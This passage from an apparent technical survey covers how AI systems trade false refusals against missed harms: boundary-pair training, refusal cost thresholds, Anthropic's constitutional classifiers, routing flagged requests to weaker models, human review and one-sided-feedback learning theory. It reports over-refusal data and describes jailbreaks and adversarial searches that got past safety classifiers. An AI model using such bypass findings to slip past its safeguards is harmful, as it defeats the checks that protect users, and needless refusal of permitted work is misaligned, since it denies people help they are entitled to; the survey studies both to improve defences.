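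Several comparisons also changed more than one thing. Replacing another model's answers, for example, changed both the source of the answers and whether WildGuard had checked them. All the results concern politics, and both models belong to the Qwen family. WildGuard selected the training refusals and also graded the boundary tests, so the trained model could have learned to meet WildGuard's particular criteria for a refusal.

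In both published example pairs, the acceptable prompt is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful one is a command. A model could learn to answer questions and refuse commands, and it would still score well on the test pairs because they came from the same generator. One of the acceptable questions refers to a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. In the other pair, the harmful prompt is a request to argue that Australia's border force enforced a refugee policy maliciously. Many people would answer that request, so the label makes sense only under a policy against all political persuasion.

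### Weakening the preference for refusal

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 method, GOAL, changes how the model learns from acceptable prompts. It first finds the ten directions that best summarize the gradients from harmful prompts. When training on an acceptable prompt that sounds risky, it removes those directions from the prompt's gradient g:

g̃ = g − Pg

Pg is the part of g that lies along the ten directions. A second loss separates the model's internal representations of harmful prompts from those of risky-sounding ones.

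They trained three older models on 500 prompts each, of which 200 were harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 acceptable but risky-sounding. The table shows how many prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset the models then answered. Ordinary fine-tuning used data built in the same way.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20% | 59% | 73% |
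| Gemma-7B | 62% | 58% | 70% |

On the Llama models, most of the improvement came from training on examples from both sides of the line, and GOAL added 11 to 14 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made Gemma slightly worse. Only special methods improved it, and ACTOR, an earlier method, did marginally better than GOAL. On two safety tests, models trained with GOAL scored higher than the original models or within about one point of them.

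The results support GOAL better than the theory does. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the gradients from harmful prompts push the model toward refusing acceptable ones, but GOAL changes only the training on acceptable prompts. A team could combine GOAL with boundary pairs, since GOAL changes the update and boundary pairs change the data.

### Answering part of a request

A model can give a partial answer instead of a full answer or a refusal. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that rewards the most helpful reply OpenAI's safety policy allows. A model asked about dangerous gases could explain which products to keep apart without giving quantities or steps.

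Suppose a missed harm is seven times as bad as a false refusal, and a request has a one-in-eight chance of being unacceptable. Answering in full and refusing then have the same expected loss, equal to 0.875 false refusals. A partial answer that gives a legitimate user 70% of the value and does 10% of the harm has an expected loss of only 0.35. With these figures, the partial answer is the best choice whenever the chance that the request is unacceptable is between about 5% and 50%. There are now two boundaries, one between full and partial answers and one between partial answers and refusals, but a mistake at either does less damage than choosing wrongly between a full answer and a refusal.

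A model can often offer something acceptable in place of what it would refuse. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model refused a request for usable material, such as instructions or code, on some tries and answered it on others. In 263 of them, the model never clearly refused in four tries once the request was rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely completing unsafe requests and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much safe completions contributed.

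Partial answers are harder to grade. A reply that omits the one detail an honest user needed is a failure, even though it contains no refusal. Reviewers therefore have to decide both whether the model should answer and what the answer should include.

### A checklist for boundary pairs

When building the pairs:

1. State in one sentence what makes one prompt acceptable and the other unacceptable. If people who know the policy can't agree on that sentence, treat the pair as contested and leave it out of training.
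2. Start with the model's actual false refusals and missed harms, then generate pairs for subjects they don't cover.
3. Keep topic, length, tone and grammatical form the same within each pair. As a test, train a simple classifier on only the first three words of each prompt. If it beats chance, the pairs contain a shortcut.
4. Have at least two people label the prompts without seeing the intended labels, and check any facts the prompts assume.
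5. Record every prompt that fails to produce a usable reply. Retry it before dropping it.
6. Use verified answers from the model being trained for the acceptable side, if it already answers such prompts well.

When auditing the trained model:

7. Keep both halves of a pair, and all pairs about the same event, together in either the training set or the test set.
8. Report false refusals and missed harms separately, along with the share of pairs in which the model got both prompts right. A model that refuses everything scores zero on that last measure. For López-Ávila and colleagues' model, boundary data raised it from between 59% and 67% to between 84% and 88%.
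9. Use a judge that detects refusals. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a harm classifier correctly labels a needless refusal "safe" and so misses the error. Matching stock phrases can also mislead. In Jordan's tests it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, when two judge models agreed on only 20.9%.
10. Check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), the best of seven automated judges matched human labels on 95.1% of replies, while two people agreed on 97.9%. That judge mistook about 6% of answers for refusals, so it would report a true false-refusal rate of 2% as nearly 8%.
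11. Count blocks by a separate classifier apart from the model's own refusals.
12. Test on ordinary traffic, other topics and general harmful prompts as well, since boundary pairs may change little outside their own subject.
13. Repeat the training with several random seeds before relying on a small difference in missed harms.

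## Setting a cautious threshold

Boundary pairs help a system tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. Without changing that ability, a team can also lower the threshold for refusal, so that the system refuses some requests that are probably fine. How far to lower it depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false refusal. The more acceptable cases there are close to the line, the more false refusals the lower threshold will cause.

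### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is unacceptable, c the cost of a false refusal and m the cost of a missed harm. Refusing does damage only if the request was acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Answering has an expected cost of pm. Refusing is therefore the better choice when pm > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c/(c + m)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If m is 99 times c, it is 1%, and the system should refuse even a request that is 98% likely to be acceptable. (Handing the request to a person is a third option, which the next section covers.)

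The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the trade-off that a threshold implies. A threshold t treats one missed harm as equal to (1 − t)/t false refusals, so a team that blocks everything with more than a 5% chance of harm is treating one missed harm as equal to 19 false refusals, even if it never chose that ratio.

Small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a team labels 300 requests that its classifier scores at about 1%, and 3 of them turn out to be unacceptable. The true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the team sets its threshold at that score, it may think it is treating one missed harm as being as bad as 99 false refusals, when the real figure could be as low as 35 or as high as 450.

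The rule also needs the earlier correction for scores calibrated on a balanced benchmark. If a share π of real requests is unacceptable, and the requests otherwise resemble those in the benchmark, the system should refuse when

benchmark odds > (c/m) · (1 − π)/π

With m = 99c and π = 1%, the right side is 1, which corresponds to a benchmark probability of 50%. If one request in 1,000 is unacceptable, the right side rises to about 10, a probability of 91%. So a threshold that looks lax on a balanced test can be the cautious choice in deployment.

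The cost c depends on what happens to a flagged case, so one product may need several thresholds. In the production system of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, while the whole system refuses 0.05%. A false alarm at the first stage wastes a little computing, so the first detector's threshold can be far more cautious than the one for refusals.

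*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a check in which Claude rates a conversation after it has replied. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 100 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, the proportion in the first section's example, the check produces 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. Refusing 999 innocent people to stop 78 others would be hard to defend for most kinds of harm, but reviewing the innocent people's conversations burdens them much less.

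### What caution costs with and without a gap

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, every case above a severity of 0.5 is unacceptable, and the learner's estimate of severity has a random error with standard deviation 0.05. Suppose the team now lowers the threshold by z standard deviations. Adding up the chance of an error over all severities gives

missed harms = 500 × [φ(z) − z·Φ(−z)]

false refusals = 500 × [φ(z) + z·Φ(z)]

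Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ is the share of the area under that curve below a given point, and 500 is the number of cases in a range one standard deviation wide. The table's figures come from these formulas and from a matching calculation for the version of the example with no cases within 0.1 of the boundary. The last column counts each missed harm as 99 false refusals.

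| Cases near the boundary? | Threshold | Missed harms | False refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 199 | 199 | about 19,900 |
| Yes | 0.45 | 42 | 542 | about 4,700 |
| Yes | 0.384 | 1.7 | 1,165 | about 1,330 |
| No | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | about 530 |
| No | 0.45 | 0.2 | 52 | about 76 |

When many cases lie near the boundary, moving the threshold to 0.45 increases the number of errors from 399 to 583 but cuts their total cost by three quarters. The cost rule puts the threshold lower still, at 0.384, where a case has a 1% chance of being unacceptable. At that threshold, the system refuses 23% of acceptable cases.

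When the band is empty, the cost rule puts the threshold almost exactly at 0.45. The system then refuses about 1% of acceptable cases, and the total cost is roughly an eighteenth of the lowest achievable without a gap. A wide safety margin is practical here because a designer can put the threshold anywhere in an empty band while affecting few legitimate users.

If the team is unsure of its numbers, setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high. With cases near the boundary, a threshold of 0.30 results in a total loss of about 2,000, while a threshold of 0.47, about equally far on the other side of the optimum, results in a loss of about 8,700. This difference depends on the example's even mix of acceptable and unacceptable cases. If acceptable requests outnumber the others a thousand to one, excess caution adds much more to the loss.

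### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have moved a long way along this trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They tuned the prototype for caution, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Paid testers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards across a whole subject. But the prototype refused too much traffic to be usable as a product.

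For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set limits on false refusals instead of assigning a weight to missed harms. They then chose the pair of thresholds, one for requests and one for replies, that caught the most attacks within those limits. The classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

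This method suits a team that can't agree on m, though the limits still imply how many false refusals the team will accept to prevent one missed harm. In the crowded example above, a limit of 542 false refusals would put the threshold at 0.45, where preventing one missed harm at the margin adds about five false refusals.

The new version blocked over 95% of a set of attacks unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which is 19 conversations. The average hid large differences between subjects:

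- On chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the false-positive rate was 1.50%.
- On chemistry questions from GPQA, which are written for experts, it was 26.05%.
- On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond the 3.6% that the model refused by itself.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26% mainly to the classifier's limited competence in chemistry. At equal robustness to attack, larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both sets of exam questions. This fits the calculation above, since a more precise estimate leaves fewer acceptable cases in doubt.

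In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared four later systems. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five.

| System | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
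| One classifier that reads the reply in light of the request | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system, with a linear probe as the first stage | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second system's designers set its threshold at the same refusal rate on WildChat as the first system's, so its improvement came from seeing more context. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems, but together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The testers, rewards and questions changed between rounds, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

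### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 changed both terms of the cost rule. A more capable model can do more damage when misused, which raises m. When the classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers it instead, which lowers c.

Suppose m is 99 times the loss from refusing a legitimate user outright, and the weaker model gives that user 80% of the value. A false alarm then loses a fifth as much, and the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.2%. This assumes that the weaker model gives no dangerous help. If it does a tenth of the harm, switching prevents only nine tenths of m, and the threshold rises to 0.22%.

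Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of June 9, describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative. The safeguards sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to Opus 4.8. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% above, because it counts sessions and covers many more subjects.

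At launch, the threshold was low enough to catch trivial questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

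Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request had to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the cybersecurity classifier, and that the safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Part of Anthropic's case for this is its estimate that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, for users in every field. A filter that blocks nearly all biology may have done less harm than that delay. The argument weakens with time, since it justifies a crude filter only until a better one is ready.

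By the autumn, the filter was narrower but still cautious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, calls the blocks "intentionally broad", and they cover much dual-use biology. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them. For the less capable Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic matched the safeguards to those models' abilities, and most requests trigger no intervention. The same question can therefore warrant different thresholds on different models.

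A false alarm does more harm when the user doesn't know about it. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI models. After complaints, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, go elsewhere or report the mistake, and reports help the developer find false refusals.

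### A wide margin around irreversible harm

As m grows without limit, c/(c + m) approaches zero, and the cost rule requires refusing anything with the slightest chance of harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a system might avoid irreversible harm without becoming useless. He defines a catastrophic failure as one from which people could never recover, even if it happened in a laboratory.

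He hopes that doing a task while staying far away from anything potentially catastrophic is not much harder than just doing the task. He also hopes that developers can train for this by distinguishing models that keep a very wide margin from models that would fail catastrophically in some situation.

Learning theory gives the first part some support. A system that only has to avoid disaster doesn't need to find the exact boundary between good and bad actions, because any threshold inside a wide gap will work. On a line with a gap of 0.01, the halving algorithm could make six mistakes before settling on a threshold that works. With a gap of 0.25, it needs only four candidate thresholds and makes at most two mistakes.

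Even two mistakes are too many if either is irreversible, so the learner has to make them on hypothetical cases. In a 2016 essay, Christiano proposed that an overseer judge hypothetical sequences of observations and actions, so that training could begin before the system acted in the world. He assumed that some way of acting avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that this can't hold if the overseer looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environments produce a disaster whatever the system does. The overseer would therefore have to judge the decision itself.

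A participant in a later online discussion objected to the hope as a whole. They argued that if people use an AI system for something as large as preventing nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe can't be a separate, limited part of the job, because all of the system's reasoning bears on it. People can divide a large task into many small decisions so that a few random errors do no lasting damage, for example by having several copies of the system vote. But if the system's picture of the world is wrong, the errors will tend to occur together.

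Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and fails if more than 30 are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is less than one in a million. If a single misunderstanding makes either all the decisions wrong or none of them, the chance of failure is 1%. Testing individual decisions would show the same 1% error rate in both cases.

Christiano replied that avoiding catastrophes is meant to keep any one decision from mattering vastly more than the rest, not to handle every way in which decisions depend on one another. He granted that it can't achieve even this limited goal in every case. He also argued that other decision-makers face many of the same difficulties, so the objection counts against his approach mainly if some unaligned AI would handle them better.

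The disagreement depends largely on whether a reviewer can recognize irreversible harm in a single step. Someone checking an agent's commands can see that deleting a company's only backup is dangerous, and can keep the agent well away from such commands. But a long negotiation or research program may go wrong through steps that each look acceptable. A wide margin around each step then gives little protection, because no step comes close to being unacceptable.

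### Redwood's injury filter

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran an experiment that Christiano had proposed. It tests the first part of his hope, and the objection about large tasks doesn't apply because each decision is separate. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. Any new injury to a character represented a catastrophe.

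A classifier scored each proposed sentence. If the score was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The researchers had people compare the quality of sentences, then lowered the threshold as far as they could without a clear loss in quality. They required 95% confidence that raters would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

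The thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.002 would treat one injury as about as bad as 500 false refusals. The researchers tested four versions of the classifier, one with ordinary training and three with increasing amounts of adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool the classifier and the developers train it on those inputs.

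| | Result across the four classifiers |
|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed | 2 or 3 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 24.5–27.8% |
| Raters' preference for filtered text | 49.2–49.6% |

Rejecting a quarter of all harmless sentences barely lowered the quality of the stories, because the model could easily write another sentence that was just as good, so the cost c was close to zero. A chatbot's output filter could do the same by discarding a doubtful reply and asking for a new one. But a filter on requests can't replace the user's question with another, and if it turned away a quarter of legitimate users, they would notice.

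Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of their reliability came from the strict thresholds, and that other researchers would need to test whether this carries over to open-ended writing. The thresholds also made it hard to tell whether adversarial training had helped. In a test of 100,033 sentences, the classifier trained without it missed 2 injuries, and the classifiers trained with it missed 2 or 3.

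The team later added a note to its announcement of the results, saying the tone had been too positive for such weak findings. In the discussion, someone suggested that future experiments use a task where both kinds of error matter, so that a very low threshold alone can't produce a good score. A team member agreed that this might have been wise, but added that the four classifiers didn't differ much at higher thresholds either.

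### Why an adversary undoes an average-case margin

An average error rate weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs. An adversary looks for mistakes, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary traffic can become the only one that matters.

Redwood's results show how much the two measures can differ. About one in 36,000 of the sentences that passed the ordinary classifier contained an injury, so someone reading at random would need a very long time to find a failure. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements needed 13 minutes on average to find one. They needed 26 minutes against the classifier with the most adversarial training, although the error rate on random sentences showed no visible change.

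How much a cautious threshold helps depends on why the system errs. A modest margin helps a lot if each rewording of a request draws a fresh random error. In the earlier example, which makes that assumption, someone who tried 1,000 rewordings at severity 0.65 had a 74% chance of getting one through. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 cuts that chance to about 3%, and lowering it to 0.384 cuts it to about 0.005%.

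A cautious threshold does much less against a blind spot. The request in code words from the first section scored −7 when the toy learner's threshold was zero. To catch it by moving the threshold alone, the team would also have to refuse everything above −7, including the curious question about household chemicals, which scored −0.4. The team can't detect such a blind spot from any average over ordinary requests.

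Between these extremes, a safety margin can limit the harm from a shallow attack. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, which often falls within the band of requests that were probably harmless anyway. It says this was true of the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026, because less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is describing its own product, although US government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong. A new classifier added in response blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

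Testing can't establish that no harder-to-find failure remains. In a simple model from Christiano, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Testers with a million seconds, or about 12 days, would find the 20th. Attackers with a thousand times as much effort would find the 30th, so fixing the first 20 would still leave them ten to exploit.

Attackers' skill also affects whether they find a jailbreak. Fable 5's external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, yet Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Experts outside the bounty program for *Constitutional Classifiers++* also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table above, with substantial effort and automated tools.

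Developers therefore try to make each attempt expensive and to notice repeated ones. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any reply, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It limits these charges to the categories with the fewest false positives, but honest users are still charged when their requests in those categories are wrongly blocked. Self-assessment gives the developer another chance to notice someone who keeps trying, but the model rating the conversation is the one the attacker may just have fooled, so both checks can fail together.

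## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

A system can refer a request to a human reviewer instead of answering or refusing it itself. Cases near the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior are the natural ones to refer because the system makes most of its mistakes there, but reviewers also disagree most about those cases.

### The referral rule

In the two-option cost rule, p is the probability that a request is unacceptable, c the cost of a false refusal and m the cost of a missed harm. The better of the two automatic decisions has an expected cost of pm or (1 − p)c, whichever is smaller. If a review costs r and the reviewer is always right, the system should refer a case when

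min(pm, (1 − p)c) > r

which is the same as r/m < p < 1 − r/c. Suppose a missed harm is as bad as 99 false refusals and a review costs a tenth of a false refusal. The system should then refer everything with a probability between about 0.1% and 90%. Without reviewers it would refuse everything above 1%, so over most of that range the reviewer's job is to release acceptable requests.

The expected loss from deciding automatically is highest at the threshold between answering and refusing, where it equals cm/(c + m). If a review costs more than that, no referral is worthwhile. When the two mistakes are equally bad, this limit is half the loss from one mistake.

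In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with definite right answers, the learner makes about 399 errors by itself. The table shows what happens if it refers every case it scores within a given distance of the threshold to human reviewers.

| Distance within which cases are referred | Cases referred | Automatic errors left | Reviews per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 399 | |
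| 0.025 | 500 | 198 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 83 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 8.5 | 13 |
| 0.15 | 3,000 | 0.4 | 120 |

Referring the fifth of cases that score within 0.1 of the threshold removes 98% of the automatic errors. A case exactly 0.1 from the threshold has a 2.3% chance of being decided wrongly, so 0.1 is the right cutoff if an error is about as bad as 44 reviews.

The saving depends on how well the score ranks errors, which differed widely among the models that Hu tested.

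### When the reviewers are unsure too

The figures so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. The learner alone would get about 390 of the 2,000 referred cases wrong, or 19.5%. Reviewers who err on 10% of them make 200 errors, raising the total from 8.5 to about 209. If they err on 20%, they make 400 errors, so the team pays for 2,000 reviews without reducing the error count.

Human review helps even less in the version of the example where judges are divided and an error is a conflict with a randomly chosen judge. The learner alone makes 624 errors. If one judge reviews each of the 2,000 referred cases, the total rises to about 637, because one judge's opinion on a contested case is a poor predictor of another's. If three judges vote on each case, the total falls to about 587, so 6,000 reviews prevent about 37 errors.

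Referring a case helps when reviewers know something the system doesn't, such as the rest of the conversation, the user's history or a specialist subject. A second opinion based on the same text may add little. Reviewers also get worse when the queue is long, as approval fatigue among Claude Code users showed.

### Learning when to refer

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and two special answers the language model could give instead of yes or no. One meant that the evidence was inconclusive, for example because a video frame was unclear, and the other that the policy didn't settle the case. A team can send the first kind of case to senior reviewers and use the second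 to improve its policy.

For all seven language models tested on English texts, the predictor ranked right decisions above wrong ones better than any single signal did. With GPT-4o-mini, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and the number of referrals among about 900 decisions fell from 331 to 148. With GPT-4o, the AUC hardly changed. On short videos in 12 languages, the AUC rose for three of nine models and fell for the other six, mostly by a small amount.

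The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues estimate that a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake, based on reviewers' time and pay and on the business lost when customers leave. That is above the limit of one half, so with a well-calibrated yes-or-no model and equally bad mistakes, no referral would save money. If the predictor finds that a decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong, reversing it costs less than asking a person, unless the answer was inconclusive and so has no opposite.

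For GPT-4o-mini, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with referrals and $127 without. But at their prices, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each caught one, so it counts every catch twice. The published accuracy scores imply that the system caught about 105 of 150 errors, and adding the cost of the reviews to the cost of the remaining errors gives roughly $120. They also assume that reviewers correct every error they see. The predictor is still clearly better than the best single signal, which would have required about $180 of reviews.

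### Tuned thresholds and conformal methods

A team also has to choose a rule for deciding, from the scores, which cases to refer. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, compared seven methods of deciding whether a passport photo meets 14 requirements, such as open eyes and a uniform background. Five of the methods included the option of requesting a new photo when the evidence was unclear, much as a moderation system refers a case to a human reviewer.

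Two of the five rules use tuned thresholds. Chow's rule triggers a retake when the probability of the more likely label is below a cutoff. The two-threshold rule passes low scores, rejects high ones, and triggers a retake for those in between. Its thresholds are chosen to minimize a total penalty of 10 per missed violation and 1 per false flag.

The other three are conformal methods, which list every plausible label for each new case. They use held-out labeled cases to set the cutoff for plausibility so that the list contains the true label about 90% of the time. The system decides if the list has exactly one label, and requests a retake if it has both or neither.

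| Rule | Compliant cases falsely flagged | Violations passed as compliant | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retakes allowed | 4.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Chow's rule | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Conformal, one cutoff for both labels | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, a cutoff for each label | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, randomized adaptive sets | 2.6% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

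The tuned thresholds did about as well as the conformal methods. This isn't surprising, because on a yes-or-no question the simpler conformal methods are also threshold rules and differ only in how they choose the thresholds. The two-threshold rule had the fewest false flags.

The conformal method with separate cutoffs adds a guarantee for each label. With one shared cutoff, the list contained the true label about 90% of the time overall, but for one requirement it included only 37% of the true violations. Separate cutoffs brought the average to between 89% and 92% for every requirement. A safety team should also want separate cutoffs, because unacceptable requests are usually so rare that missing many of them barely changes the overall figure.

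To limit the chance of excluding the true label to α, the guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 labeled examples of each class, which is 9 for α = 10% and 999 for α = 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and attackers can break that assumption.

Combining many requirements is also difficult, because all 14 lists contained the right label for only 27% of photos. Correcting for this raised the figure to 91% but sent at least 96% of photos for a retake. A content filter with 14 policy categories could have the same problem if certainty were required for all of them. The correction isn't needed to limit missed violations, though, because a bad photo gets through only if the system misses the requirement it violates.

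The photos were synthetic, and each broke exactly one rule, which made violations easier to identify. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova say this accounts for most of the drop in false flags before any retakes, so the accuracy figures may not hold for real photos.

### Feedback only after an answer

If a system answers a harmful request, someone may notice the harm and report it, but if it refuses a harmless one, the conversation often ends there and the system receives no label showing that the request was fine. Without such labels, it can keep making the same error.

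Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting". A learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, but it learns which kind an apple was only by tasting it. For a chatbot, answering corresponds to tasting. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users seldom check the messages it removes.

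Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the model, found a general way to convert an ordinary online learner into one that works with this feedback. The converted learner sometimes answers at random when the original would refuse, in order to get a label. If the original makes at most A missed harms and B false refusals, the converted one makes an expected number of mistakes over T cases of at most

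A + 2√(T·B)

A perceptron with R = 1 and a margin of 0.1 makes at most 100 mistakes with full feedback. With one-sided feedback over a million cases, the formula gives a limit of about 20,000 mistakes. Unlike the full-feedback limit, this one grows with the number of cases.

Raman and colleagues proved that when some rule in the class gets every label right, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes can grow in only three ways.

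**The number of mistakes can stay constant.** Suppose every kind of request is acceptable except one. The learner answers everything until its first mistake, which identifies the exception, and then makes no more mistakes. The number of mistakes also has a fixed limit when the list of candidate rules is finite. The learner answers whenever at least one remaining candidate calls the request acceptable, so each mistake eliminates at least one candidate. With the 100 candidate thresholds from the earlier example, it makes at most 99 mistakes, all missed harms, compared with six under full feedback.

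**The number of mistakes can grow as √T.** Suppose there are unlimited kinds of request and only one is acceptable. The learner could refuse each kind until it has appeared √T times, then answer once to find out whether it is acceptable. In a million cases, at most 1,000 kinds can appear 1,000 times each, so there are at most 1,000 missed harms. The learner also refuses the acceptable kind at most 1,000 times before trying it. With full feedback, one mistake would be enough to identify the acceptable kind.

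It can grow linearly in T for classes that have no finite mistake bound even with full feedback, such as thresholds without a gap.

The first two classes both have a Littlestone dimension of 1, so the dimension doesn't distinguish them. Raman and colleagues use a measure called the effective width. It is based on the adversary's branching tree, but each path ends once it has included w acceptable cases. The effective width is the smallest w for which these trees have bounded depth. The number of mistakes is constant if the width is 1, grows as √T if the width is larger but finite, and grows as T if it is infinite.

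### Learners without chance, and learners that choose the order

Answering suspicious requests at random may be hard to defend. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) shows that a learner can avoid randomness. If the class has Littlestone dimension L, the paper's algorithm makes at most on the order of √(L·T·log T) mistakes over T cases, compared with √(L·T) for the best randomized learners. At a million cases, the deterministic bound is about 3.7 times larger, ignoring constants. In exchange, it holds on every run, not just on average.

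The gap in mistakes between deterministic and randomized learners is wider when labels are noisy. Suppose the best rule errs on 1,000 of a million cases. For classes in the √T group, ignoring constants and logarithms, a randomized learner can keep its mistakes to about 2,000, while a deterministic one may make over 30,000.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that sees all n cases in advance and chooses their order, as a company does when it decides which job applicants to interview. As n increases, the number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows as n. Thresholds without a gap move from the worst group to the best, because the earlier one-mistake strategy of working upward from the lowest case needs feedback only when the learner answers. When only one of unlimited kinds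 is acceptable, choosing the order doesn't help much, and mistakes still grow roughly as √n. A team can choose the order when working through a stored backlog, but a live filter has to handle cases as they arrive.

### When more than one answer is right

These models assume that each request has one correct label. In Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a rule may allow several. A policy might require an answer to one request, require a refusal to another and permit either for a third. The learner also predicts a set of labels, and it succeeds if

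y ∈ prediction ⊆ permitted labels

where y is the label that it then observes. It can be overconfident, by leaving out the observed label, or underconfident, by including a label that the policy forbids.

Underconfidence is hard to detect. Suppose the learner predicts "either" for a request that should be refused under the policy. A reviewer refuses it, which fits the prediction, so the reviewer's decision doesn't reveal the mistake. Kosoy shows that one can translate any apple-tasting problem into this model without changing its best mistake bound. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds again stay constant, grow as √T or grow as T.

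This model suits a policy that deliberately leaves reviewers some discretion. It suits raw disagreement among reviewers less well, because it doesn't account for careless labels or distinguish a request that splits reviewers 95/5 from one that splits them evenly.

### How closely this matches deployed systems

Deployed systems differ from the apple-tasting model in two ways. Some refusals produce feedback, since users complain, rephrase or appeal. Answering also doesn't reliably reveal whether answering was a mistake. A person who gets dangerous instructions has no reason to report the mistake, and the harm may happen months later or never be traced to the chatbot.

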